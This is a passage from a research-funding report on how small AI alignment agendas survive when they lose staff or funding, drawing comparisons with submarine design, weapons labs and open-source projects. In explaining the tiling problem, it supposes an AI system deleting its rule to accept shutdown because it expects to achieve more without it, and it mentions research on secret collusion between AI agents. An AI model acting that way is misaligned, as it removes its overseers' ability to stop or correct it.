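The other danger is that the professor leaves. Watanabe's retirement date was predictable decades in advance, and by then some of his former students had their own posts. Murfet left much sooner, giving up academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. The agenda now had a full-time leader, but Melbourne's students lost a supervisor who could teach them the subject.

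Students Murfet had already trained could carry on. Liam Carroll wrote a master's thesis with him in 2021 and then worked independently on a grant. He now has a research post at Gradient Institute that Timaeus helps to fund (Gradient Institute, *Liam Carroll*). It is less clear who will train new students. Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for such people. A funder that hires a professor away from a university could offer to pay for the professor to keep supervising students there one day a week, if the university agrees.

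### Footholds that funders paid for

Singular learning theory became useful to alignment without anyone planning it, but some funders have since tried to establish subjects in universities deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer $500,000 for 2021 to 2025 to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab studies the decision theory and game theory that AI systems would need to cooperate with each other. It also runs workshops, online seminars and visitor programmes so that people at other universities can learn the subject.

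A smaller grant of £166,370 helped Jakob Foerster establish a laboratory at Oxford by paying for its first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The grant ended in 2023. In February 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* named two of Foerster's doctoral students among 14 new fellows, so his group was still training people in the subject more than two years later. Such continued training is the purpose of a foothold, though Foerster might have built a successful laboratory without the grant.

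The fellowships are a cheap way to influence what doctoral students work on. Most of the 14 fellows already had a university place and a supervisor. They get budgets for conferences and computing, and invitations to events where they can meet others in the field. The highest-ranked applicants can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. The foundation received 240 applications, 35% more than the year before. However, fellows can change subject after graduating, and their projects range widely, from detecting secret collusion between AI agents to building consensus among people.

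Assistance games have had a university home for longer. In an assistance game, an AI system tries to help a person whose goals it has to learn as it goes along. Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the idea, and its doctoral students took their training elsewhere. Dylan Hadfield-Menell went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arb Research lists Rohin Shah among the safety researchers at Google DeepMind. But researchers can move to new institutions without continuing the agenda there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Hadfield-Menell, for instance, paid for a contest about cooperation with unfamiliar partners, which is a related but different subject.

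A conference needs much less commitment from a university. Iliad planned a five-day meeting on agent foundations, the third in a series, at Carnegie Mellon for 2 to 6 March 2026, with about 35 people. Gietelink Oldenziel was among those who announced it. Meetings like this might produce more introductions of the kind he made by email, but they can't provide anyone with a salary for the rest of the year.

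Some agent foundations researchers have since found jobs outside academia. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes planned work on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research. Resolution can probably pay more than a university and won't require the researchers to publish steadily, but their jobs depend on one organisation, which has a single funder for now.

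### Grants for theory

The largest recent effort to bring academics into alignment is the Alignment Project, which also publishes the problem list described earlier. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund had grown to £27 million by the time of its first awards. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants can be as large as £1 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), and the project also offers computing power.

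Several of the grants support unusual theoretical work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.

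These projects bring established professors and their existing tools to alignment. That could create new footholds, but it's different from sustaining a small existing agenda. UK AISI judged proposals on innovation, among other things, and a plan to keep an old theory alive might score poorly on that. The next funding round may also reflect different interests, because several of the people who ran the fund have left for Resolution.

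Smaller grants may suit a minority agenda better. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Joseph Halpern at Cornell $123,682 for 2023 to 2025 to define intention, including intentions shared by several agents. In Japan, KAKEN (2024) lists a five-year grant of about a million yen a year for calculating still-unknown quantities in singular learning theory. Resolution has a small budget for grants to outside researchers and for infrastructure the field shares, so it could support theories it doesn't study itself.

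### What a university post costs

The figures below cover different things, so they are only a rough guide. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which supports one of the 2026 Cooperative AI fellows, pays $37,000 a year to the student and $16,000 to the university. This is a useful official benchmark for the cost of funding a doctoral student.

| Support | Cost per year | What it pays for |
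|---|---|---|
| Watanabe's last grant | About $5,000 | Research expenses of a professor who already has a salary |
| Cooperative AI top-up | Up to $40,000 | A doctoral student's living costs, on top of other support |
| National Science Foundation fellowship | $53,000 | A doctoral student's stipend and a contribution to university costs |
| Grant for Foerster's first postdoctoral researcher | £55,000–83,000 | The whole grant, spread over three years or two |
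| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | $100,000–125,000 | Research and events, spread over five years or four |

A doctoral student costs about as much per hour of work as one of Dovetail's first fellows, but is better value for an agenda that takes three months to learn. Someone on a five-year doctorate would spend about 5% of their time learning the agenda, whereas a three-month fellow would spend all of it. A short fellowship is still a cheap way to find out whether somebody likes the subject before they commit to five years.

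To keep the subject going, a professor could take a new student every four years, so that each student overlaps with the previous one for a year. If doctorates last five years, the professor would have 1.25 students on average, costing about $66,000 a year at the National Science Foundation's rate. The professor has to be interested already, because a small grant is unlikely to change anyone's mind. A group that is running out of money could start by writing to professors in neighbouring fields, enclosing its best explanation of the agenda and one self-contained problem, and should expect to write more than once.

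## Part-time and independent researchers

Establishing a research agenda at a university takes years. Until then, an agenda that has lost its funding depends on whoever keeps working on it, perhaps one former team member living on donations or a few people with other jobs. They can do three kinds of work.

A caretaker repairs the code, updates the problem list and answers newcomers' questions, but doesn't try to produce new results. A part-time researcher still tries to produce them, and so keeps practising the judgement that is hard to preserve in writing. An expert on call has moved to other work but has agreed to answer questions.

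| Role | Time | Rough yearly cost | What it preserves | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert on call | 20–40 hours a year | $2,000–4,000 | Reasons for past choices | Memory fades, or a new employer objects |
| Caretaker | One day a week | $18,000 | Working code, a current problem list, someone to ask | The caretaker knows the materials but can't continue the research |
| Part-time researcher | Half-time | $72,000 | Judgement about what to try next | The researcher drifts to other topics or runs out of money |

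These costs assume the expert earns $100 an hour and the caretaker is paid at the rate of the 2024 TransformerLens stipend. The researcher's cost is half of Abram Demski's budget for a full year. Someone with a university salary may cost less. For example, *Steve Petersen seeking funding* asks for $12,000 a semester to free Petersen, a philosopher with a theory of abstraction, from some of his teaching.

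One person can do more than one of these jobs, though few people are good at all of them. Demski, for example, recorded hours of meetings about his agenda but couldn't bring himself to edit them. A caretaker without research talent could have put them online within weeks.

### How often software projects survive losing their main developer

Nobody has measured how often research agendas survive the loss of a key person, but there are good data on open-source software. Programmers define a project's truck factor as the number of people who would have to be hit by a truck before the project was in serious trouble.

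*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated the truck factor of 1,932 popular GitHub projects. The truck factor is the size of the smallest group of people who were the main developers of at least half a project's files, as identified by a program. In 57% of the projects, that group was a single person. In 315 projects, the whole group had left at some point, and 128 of these (41%) recovered because someone new took over. One new person was enough in 86% of the recoveries.

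Less popular projects did worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo et al., 2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many endorsed by only a few dozen users. About 90% had lost all their main developers at least once, and 27% of those attracted a new main developer.

Even the lower survival rate may overstate an alignment agenda's chances. Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 people who had taken over a project, and the most common reason was that they were using the software themselves. A theoretical agenda with three researchers has hardly any such users. The 41% figure also leaves out some of the worst cases, where all work stopped with the main developer. Those projects are not among the 315 because the study counted a developer as gone only if somebody else was still changing the code at least a year later.

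About 64% of the recoveries came within a year of the loss. On these figures, a project that had not recovered after a year had only about a 20% chance of recovering later. In just over half of the recoveries, all the new main developers had contributed to the project before. A group should therefore choose a caretaker from among its past collaborators before it closes.

A team should also give a second person control of its code, website and shared email address while everyone is still there. This takes an afternoon. Five of the people Avelino and colleagues surveyed said they had struggled to get access to the main repository, in some cases because the owners had disappeared. Only lack of time was a more common complaint.

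Some people who leave come back. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had a 35–55% chance of returning. A prominent example in alignment is Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and was leading ARC again by August 2026. ARC had kept working in the meantime, so he had a group to return to, whereas an expert on call for a dormant agenda would have to rebuild one.

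### Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of agency and goals, is the best-documented case of an alignment agenda losing its main institution. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had supported an agent foundations team for years. In June 2024, it announced that the team, which included Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024).

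Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was improving. By then, MIRI was putting most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive and administer the money the group raised. They decided against both but praised the team's work.

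Critics pointed out that a halt is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and that MIRI was letting go of people who might use it. One supporter of the team drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research should be ready in case AI systems could one day speed it up. After talking to the researchers, the supporter concluded that they would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work and could raise its own money.

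MIRI had a good reason not to expect quick results, but it is a less persuasive reason to reject fiscal sponsorship. Sponsorship would have required MIRI to do some administration but not to pay salaries, and the researchers soon had to find that administrative help elsewhere.

### What Demski kept going

Demski had been on the team since 2017. He wrote in August, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024), that discussions about the team's future and then applications for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. The closure therefore began to reduce his research months before it happened.

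His main subject is the tiling agents problem, which is to work out when an AI system that can change itself will choose to keep a particular property. Suppose a system has a rule that it must accept a shutdown command. If it expects its future self to achieve more without the rule, it has a reason to delete the rule. A property tiles if a system that has it will make sure its successors have it too.

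A system usually can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do. People trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves because they know its goal, and Demski wants theorems that justify this kind of trust. Updateless decision theory has a simple tiling result, but it applies only if the system can foresee its successor's decisions in detail. Researchers have tried to remove this limitation by combining the theory with uncertainty about the results of long calculations, but they haven't fully succeeded.

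Demski's funding request on Manifund, *Understanding Trust*, shows how one person kept this work alive. He budgeted $144,000 for 2025, with $124,800 for pay and $19,200 for health insurance. Small recurring donations brought in around $2,000 a month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, advanced him $10,000 but later rejected his full application. Most of the money, about $100,000, came from one private donor. Working out how to transfer it took about six months and required some lawyers' fees, a problem that a fiscal sponsor could have solved.

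Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else from the earlier effort who was still working on tiling. He did not promise to work on it full-time himself, but gave a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of the year on it. At exactly 60%, the $144,000 would buy about seven months of work, and the agenda's entire staff would be 0.6 FTE.

He still produced a good deal. He finished a paper on trust with two of his mentees in 2025 and published a second paper later that year. The first treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known effects, while the second allows for the chance that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, which is closer to the situation of a real computer program. In November he published an essay every day. He obtained funding for 2025 and 2026, and began raising money for 2027 in January 2026.

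Losing his job may have made Demski's agenda easier to preserve, because he planned to work more openly after leaving. He said that MIRI's secrecy had left him burned out and that research is slower without outside feedback. He also had many unpublished results and ideas, which would have been hard for anyone else to recover if he had stopped in the summer of 2024.

### AFFINE, the attempt at a shared home

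Several people wanted the former MIRI researchers to have a new organisation. The team had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the first idea was an umbrella body that would host individuals. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for several of them but received relatively little money, and the researchers mostly continued to apply separately.

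The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $165,000 for AFFINE's technical research and $79,000 for its work on algorithm design. Together, these would support fewer than two people on Demski's budget. The same round recommended $593,000 for a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat, whose theory of concepts gives Demski much of his current hope for the field. Half of that money was to go through MIRI, which evidently still had ties to this kind of research. The fund was willing to support agent foundations, but it recommended more than twice as much for one person's programme as for a shared organisation.

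AFFINE then turned to teaching, and held a seminar near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* had set a minimum budget of $179,520 for the seminar, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists two grants for AFFINE's technical research in 2026, of $37,000 and $166,000.

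Demski and Vanessa Kosoy were among the mentors. According to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), there were too few good mentors to teach everyone individually, so the participants mostly taught each other. An app showed who was willing to explain which topic. Halfway through, the organisers stopped the event to tell participants that they were too focused on producing visible results.

A month later, participants rated the seminar 9.1 out of 10 on average when asked if they would recommend it, and they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. The number of lasting contacts is more relevant here, because an agenda loses its network, among other things, when its organisation closes. Neither figure shows whether participants could now do research in agent foundations, and the organisers deliberately avoided measuring output.

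AFFINE's own position was still precarious. In Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, its core team of three asked donors for two months of minimum-wage pay to prepare a second seminar, planned for January, and a longer fellowship.

### Whether agent foundations could pass a revival test

Agent foundations as a whole stayed active. By the end of 2026 it had more institutional support than when MIRI closed its team, including the new group at Resolution, Dovetail's fellowships and a series of conferences. Research on tiling came much closer to stopping, because for a time it seems to have depended on Demski alone.

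Newcomers would probably manage the first task of a revival test, reproducing a core result, since the simple tiling theorem is public. The second task could be to explain why attempts to extend the theorem to less predictable successors had failed. In mid-2024 they would have struggled with this because much of the relevant work was unpublished. They would have a better chance now, with two more papers, the essays and the recorded meetings.

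The third task, extending the work to a new case, is the most doubtful. Demski's two co-authors had his help throughout, so their success doesn't show what people could do without him. AFFINE could test this fairly cheaply by having two former participants who haven't worked with Demski spend three months attempting all three tasks. One of the co-authors could act as caretaker and answer questions.

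Demski accepts much of MIRI's pessimism. He writes in his funding request that progress has been slow, that abstract research often takes decades to find applications, and that the work may therefore come too late. But AI systems may be speeding it up. The AFFINE retrospective quotes him as saying that Anthropic's Claude 4.8 had passed "some sort of tipping point" in helping him keep making progress. If tiling research does speed up, it will matter a great deal that someone was still doing it in 2026.

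### Two agendas that stayed active

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, another mathematical approach to agents, has also survived with very few people. Arb Research put the agenda's staff at about three FTEs in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 that year for her group, CORAL, slightly less than Demski's budget for himself. Unless CORAL's researchers are very poorly paid, the group must have other income.

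Kosoy's agenda has a larger staff than Demski's, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer. Kosoy set its direction and developed much of its mathematics, so its truck factor could still be one. A caretaker would first have to learn infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent considers a set of possible probability distributions and plans for the worst of them. However, Demski lists infra-Bayesianism among the tools he might use for tiling. When two small agendas share mathematics, researchers on one could be on-call experts for part of the other.

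AI safety via debate, the training method behind most of UK AISI's 2025 problem list, has been much easier to sustain. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei introduced it in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. Irving later took the idea to Google DeepMind and then to UK AISI. Each employer paid him a salary and was interested in the work, so he never needed a grant to continue it.

Work on debate doesn't appear to have lapsed. After Irving left OpenAI, Beth Barnes and Christiano continued the work there and described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Researchers at New York University tested debates on human judges in 2022 and 2023. Irving and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published a new version of the theory in 2023. Longterm Wiki records that Ethan Perez of Anthropic received a best-paper award for work on debate at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference,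 in 2024. Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed their answer to obfuscated arguments in 2025. The longest gap between these publications is about two and a half years, from May 2018 to December 2020, when researchers at OpenAI were still working on debate.

Irving was therefore important to continuing the agenda, but others continued it too. Researchers can also test debate on today's language models and publish the results, which they can't do with tiling. This gives companies, universities and governments their own reasons to fund debate. Founders are less likely to continue an agenda in a new job if it has no experiments.

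### Two part-time people or one full-time person

If a funder can pay for five days of work a week, hiring two people half-time should preserve an agenda better than hiring one full-time. If each person has a one in five chance of leaving in any year, the chance of losing the whole staff that year is 20% with one researcher and 4% with two. Over five years, the risk is 67% with one and 18% with two, assuming that whenever one of the two leaves, the other trains a replacement before the next year starts.

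Two people can explain the work to each other, which exposes gaps in what they have written down. When one leaves, the other can teach a successor, much as TransformerLens's old and new maintainers overlapped for months.

These percentages assume that people leave independently, which is often false. In the study by Avelino and colleagues, projects with one main developer made up a little over half of the sample and 66% of the losses. If departures were independent, projects with several main developers should have had a much smaller share of the losses. Two researchers paid by the same fund may both have to leave when it closes. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing a second person with a different source of income, such as Petersen, who would keep his university salary if every alignment fund shut down.

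A more serious objection is that people who divide their time get little research done. Everyone has to read new papers, attend meetings and apply for money, however few hours they work. If this takes a day a week, a full-time researcher has four days left for research, two half-time researchers have three between them, and two people who each work one day a week have none. Hard theoretical problems also need long periods of concentration, which a second job interrupts.

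The need to find funding also distracts researchers who have no employer. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an independent researcher, nine months of which were funded, and names funding as the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. Two half-time researchers who each depend on grants have to write two sets of applications, and a funder can spare them much of this work by paying for several years at once.

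A funder could instead split the same five days between a researcher working four days a week and a caretaker working one. After a day of reading and administration, the researcher would still have three days for research, the same total as two half-time researchers, but with far fewer interruptions. The caretaker could not take over the research if the researcher left, but would know where everything was, which attempts had failed and whom to ask, and could keep the materials usable while the funder looked for a successor. This arrangement is probably better for an agenda that is still producing results. If the aim is only to keep the agenda revivable, two half-time researchers are safer, because either could restart the work.

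## Small teams kept in practice in other fields

Navies face the same choice between paying specialists through a quiet period and letting them go. Submarines last for decades, so a shipyard may finish designing one class years before anyone orders the next. Because the sums are large, governments have paid researchers to work out how many underused designers are worth keeping.

### RAND's estimate for American submarines

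In 2005 the US Navy expected a gap in the design of new nuclear submarine classes, the first since it began building nuclear submarines. Design of the Virginia class was winding down, and the Navy's plans implied that work on the next class would not start until about 2014. The Navy asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, whether the country's two submarine-design yards should keep more designers than they had work for. RAND answered in *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007).

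RAND's researchers compared two policies for a yard whose work was running out. It could cut staff as work declined and hire again in 2014, or cut only to a chosen number and keep paying that core until the new work arrived. A computer model simulated both policies in three-month steps, comparing the design work due in each step with the amount the staff could finish, given their number and experience. New recruits worked slowly, and experienced colleagues lost time teaching them. Unfinished work carried over and delayed the submarine. The researchers then added up wages, overheads, recruitment, training and severance pay, and repeated the calculation for cores of different sizes.

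They assumed that the next design would take 15 years and 35 million hours of work, as the Virginia class did, and that one shipyard would do all of it. The totals below are in 2006 dollars and cover both the gap and the new design.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Delay if the yard cuts staff to match its orders | About 3 years | About 7 years |
| Core with the lowest total cost | 800 people | 1,050 people |
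| Cost of keeping that core through the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
| Total cost with that core | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost without it | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Total cost of starting in 2009 and taking 20 years | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

According to *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), the recommended cores include people needed for other work, and Electric Boat expected to have such work for at least 400 people. A yard needs 2,500 to 3,000 designers and engineers at the peak of a project, according to a newspaper report on the study, *Study suggests Navy speed up sub work* (Glass, 2007). The recommended cores were therefore roughly 27% to 42% of the peak.

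The best core size depended much more on how much work the next design needed than on how long the wait was. If the design needed 30% more work, the core should usually be about 30% larger. For start dates from 2009 to 2018, Electric Boat's best core size ranged only from 750 to 850 people, but each year of delay added about $100 million to the cost.

The estimates have weaknesses. The shipyards supplied the figures for hiring, training and productivity, and they stood to gain if the Navy paid for a core. The model also adds 1% to the cost of a design for every 1% that it runs late, a rule based on four past programmes. In one of them, the Seawolf class, costs grew by 212% and the schedule by 107%. Other assumptions may understate a core's value. For example, the model assumes that a yard can always rebuild its workforce, however small it has become, and so never loses a skill for good.

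The Navy also knew roughly when its old submarines would wear out, whereas nobody knows if anyone will want a dormant alignment agenda again. The value of a core depends heavily on how likely it is to be needed. On the figures in the table, Electric Boat's core costs $600 million and later saves about $1 billion, so it breaks even if the chance of a new design is 60%. Newport News's core breaks even at 30%.

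### What the designers would do while they waited

People paid to wait also have to stay good at their jobs. Both shipyards believed that designers who move to supporting existing submarines start to lose their skill at new design after about a year. That work involves solving problems in parts of a finished design rather than creating a whole one. Similarly, the caretaker of an alignment agenda who spends one day a week repairing code will probably become worse at choosing research problems.

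RAND looked at several ways to keep submarine designers in practice. They could upgrade the Virginia class, but upgrades rarely involve reshaping the hull or fitting a whole submarine together. They could also design submarines that nobody intends to build. Germany paid for a new design every six years, and many were never built. But a concept team has only 25 to 50 people, and they never find out from construction or sea trials whether their ideas work. Schank told Glass that the work should produce something useful and "can't be just a make-work exercise."

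Alignment researchers who have working code and a fixed scoring method can get feedback on their ideas with little effort, but those whose agenda is mostly informal argument need colleagues to criticise their work.

RAND preferred to avoid the gap, so its main recommendation was that the Navy seriously consider starting the next design in 2009 and spreading the same work over 20 years. Peak staffing would be about half as high, and filling what remained of the gap would cost no more than about $50 million. The disadvantages were five more years of overhead, more opportunities for the Navy to change its mind, and the risk of launching a submarine with outdated technology.

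An alignment group could stretch its money in a similar way. On Abram Demski's budget of $144,000 a year, $432,000 could pay three researchers for one year or one researcher for three years. If a new funder appeared within those three years, the agenda would never become dormant. However, the group would do less research now, when all three researchers could still work together, and AI may change too much in three years for the slower work to be useful. Stretching the money therefore suits a mathematical theory better than a study of particular models.

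The Navy did start early. By May 2010 it was designing its next missile submarine, with $497.4 million for research and development in that year's budget (O'Rourke, 2010, *Navy SSBN(X) Ballistic Missile Submarine Program*). This doesn't prove that RAND persuaded it, since the first of the old submarines was due to retire in 2027 and the Navy needed a replacement anyway.

The early start didn't prevent delays. The new submarines became the Columbia class, and the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* reports an estimated delay of 12 to 16 months for the first one. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that problems with design, materials and quality were delaying construction. A restart after a long gap might have gone worse, but nobody can test that.

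### Britain's restart with the Astute class

RAND's researchers had a recent example of a bad restart in Britain's Astute submarine program. Britain had usually completed the first submarine of a new class every eight to ten years, so designers could move from one project to the next. But 16 years separated the first Vanguard submarine from the expected completion of the first Astute. Employment at the Barrow shipyard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard built surface ships in the meantime, which gave some people work but no practice designing submarines.

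RAND later described the results in *Learning from Experience* (2011). The government signed a contract for three Astute submarines in 1997. By 2009, auditors estimated that the contract would cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than its original price and that the first submarine was 57 months late. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts that designers had hoped to reuse were no longer available. Barrow's craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail, using their experience to decide how to build what was shown. A newcomer would therefore have learned much less from the old drawings than an experienced worker could.

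The project recovered partly because another organisation, Electric Boat, still had the skills from its ongoing work on the Virginia class. From 2003, about 100 of its designers and managers helped to set up the design software, produce detailed drawings and plan the work. About a dozen went to Barrow, and the rest worked from the United States. One Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director.

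A small alignment agenda might similarly depend on people who practise related methods elsewhere. Before it closes, a group could identify them and ask if they would help restart the work. This fails if both groups shrink at once. *Sustaining Design and Production Resources* (2005), an earlier RAND study for Britain's Ministry of Defence, warned that Britain and the United States were about to run short of design work at the same time. Two alignment groups with the same funder face a similar risk, because both could lose funding at once.

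The Astute's trouble had other causes besides the gap, and according to the 2005 study, it would be difficult to separate their effects. The government had cut its own expert staff and handed responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years. Officials expected new design software to save money, but it raised costs, and construction began when very little of the design was complete. RAND concluded in 2011 that a government doesn't always have to avoid a gap, but should include the cost of rebuilding skills in its plans.

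The 2005 study also estimated a minimum core for Britain of about 200 designers and engineers, costing perhaps £15 million a year. This is much smaller than the American cores, partly because RAND was estimating the fewest people who could keep the expertise alive, whereas the American numbers were those that made the next project cheapest. An alignment funder also has to choose between these aims. One person may be enough to keep an agenda's ideas in use, but restarting it within months may require several.

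The British method is easier to adapt to a small agenda. RAND listed the skills needed for submarine design and estimated how many people each required, from a few in some specialties to around two dozen in marine engineering. A theoretical agenda may need only two or three skills, and one researcher might have them all. Applying the American percentages to a team of three would also give a core of about one. But if that person left, nobody would remain to teach a replacement, as there would be if a core of 200 lost ten people.

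Britain later paid to avoid another gap. After postponing the replacement of its missile submarines, the government slowed construction of the Astute class so that the industry would not run out of work. The National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011* records a 13-month deferral. According to DefenceTalk's *Royal Navy faces shortage of attack submarines*, the delays added £200 million to the cost and would leave the navy short of submarines for part of the following decade. Keeping people in practice can reduce what they produce in the meantime, and that loss would not appear in an upkeep budget.

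### A law that requires practice

American nuclear weapons laboratories have had a similar worry because, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, skills decay when nobody uses them. In 2006 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the country's ability to maintain and replace its strategic weapons. RAND reports that the board judged capabilities marginal in some areas and recommended a programme to sustain key skills between design projects.

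In 2015, Congress made it national policy to "continually exercise" the capabilities needed to design and produce nuclear weapons. One aim of the resulting Stockpile Responsiveness Program is to pass on direct experience from one generation of designers to the next. The programme received about $70 million in fiscal year 2021, roughly 0.5% of the $15.3 billion budget for weapons activities. It is hard to tell how much this practice adds, because designers also get real work from the laboratories' large modernisation projects.

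An alignment funder could copy the requirement but set a higher percentage, since half of one per cent of a three-person agenda's $432,000 budget is $2,160, which would pay for less than four days of one researcher's time. A useful exercise might be for two people to spend three months a year trying to extend the agenda to a new case, which would cost $72,000 a year at Demski's rate. A caretaker working one day a week would cost $18,000 at the lower rate of the 2024 TransformerLens stipend.

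Such an exercise would reveal missing code or forgotten arguments while someone could still fix them. It could also keep the agenda up to date with current AI systems, which change much faster than submarines or weapons. But if the two people produced a new result each year, the agenda would no longer be dormant, and the funder would be paying for a very small research programme that should be judged partly by the quality of its research.

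### What the F-22's stored tools could not save

When the last F-22 fighters left the factory in 2011 and 2012, the US Air Force stored more than 30,000 production tools at an army depot in California. Lockheed Martin, which built the aircraft, also filmed workers explaining and carrying out difficult steps so that a future workforce could learn from them.

In 2017 the Air Force told Congress that 194 more F-22s would cost about $50 billion. Roughly $10 billion of this, or about $50 million per aircraft, was the one-off cost of restarting production. Storing tools doesn't keep suppliers in business, and some of the aircraft's electronics had become obsolete. The Air Force had no plans to restart production and wanted to spend its money on newer aircraft, so no new workforce has had to learn from the films how to build a complete F-22.

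The estimate shows that most of the restart cost can remain despite a thorough archive when the product depends on hundreds of other companies. Storing the tools may still have been worthwhile, because replacing them would presumably have made a restart even more expensive.

An alignment agenda has few physical assets, and copying its code and data costs almost nothing. AI agents can also repair much of the old software, so the $10 billion has no real equivalent. The Air Force's preference for newer aircraft is more relevant, because a better method may exist by the time somebody could revive an alignment agenda. In that case, even a perfect archive would not make the old agenda worth restarting.

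### Phage therapy in Georgia

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and doctors began using them to treat infections about a century ago. Most Western countries lost interest once antibiotics became available, but the Soviet Union kept using them. The Eliava Institute in Tbilisi, founded in 1923, collected phages, prepared mixtures of them for hospitals and trained people to use them. It lost most of its funding and customers when the Soviet Union broke up, but its staff kept the collection and continued to treat patients. As more bacteria became resistant to antibiotics, foreign researchers took a new interest in their work.

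A team of Swiss and Georgian researchers, including Lorenz Leitner and Thomas Kessler, used one of the institute's phage mixtures in a trial on urinary infections. They first tested it on bacteria from patients, and it worked against 41% of the samples. Specialists then adapted the phages by repeatedly growing them with bacteria that had survived them, which raised the figure to 75%. Freezing the phages would have preserved the original mixture, but the researchers also needed people who knew how to update it.

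The team published its randomised trial in 2021. The infection cleared in 18% of the patients who received phages, 28% of those who received a placebo and 35% of those who received antibiotics. With only 97 patients in the analysis, these differences could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that the phages worked better than the placebo. Even so, the institute had preserved the ability to test the treatment. This is a good reason to preserve an uncertain alignment agenda too, since people may later have better ways to find out whether it is right.

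Unlike an alignment group's files, the phage collection needed freezers and reliable electricity. In other ways the institute had an easier task. Bacteria evolve, but the basic method of matching phages to them has stayed much the same for decades, while a new kind of AI model can make an interpretability method useless. Patients also gave the institute's staff an income and regular practice. Researchers with a dormant agenda would need other work that uses the same skills, such as teaching a course on the agenda's mathematics or applying its tools to a neighbouring problem.

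## Whether AI systems can revive an agenda from its records

Paying specialists to stay in practice wastes money if AI systems can supply the same skills more cheaply when the work restarts. These systems can read everything an agenda has published, repair its code, prove theorems and run as thousands of copies at once. If they can also restart the research, a group could save its files, let its staff go and spend nothing until someone wants to revive the agenda.

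This plan assumes that the files contain what the AI systems need, that the systems can continue the research from there, and that somebody can tell good results from bad ones. It also assumes that all of this will work within months, at a price the people reviving the agenda can afford.

### Where the plan looks strongest

In OpenAI's run on about 4,000 precisely stated mathematics problems, AI systems already did much of what the plan requires. They could also help with the parts of an alignment agenda that are precise conjectures, such as some of ARC's conjectures.

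AI agents have also done alignment research that had a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment by Wen and others in which several agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong training. Here a weaker model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the stronger model's performance after training, and the agents outperformed human experts in a limited comparison.

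The agents used the score to decide which changes to keep, so they didn't need a supervisor's opinion of each one. But people had to choose that score, and a high score doesn't show that the method would work with human supervisors. Most dormant agendas also include important questions that have no such score.

### Three tests on less tidy problems

Three research groups tested agents on more open-ended work in 2026. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave agents a scientific paper, its code and data, and a follow-up project that one of the paper's authors had proposed (*Into the Unknown*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main question of an unpublished AI paper, but not the paper itself. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

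| | Lee and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Owen and Bye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Computational science, such as plasma physics and quantum computing | Two machine-learning questions, one about language models' personas | Further training of language models |
| What the agents had | Paper, code, data, a direction and the conditions for success | A research question and the internet | Starting code and a strong method to beat |
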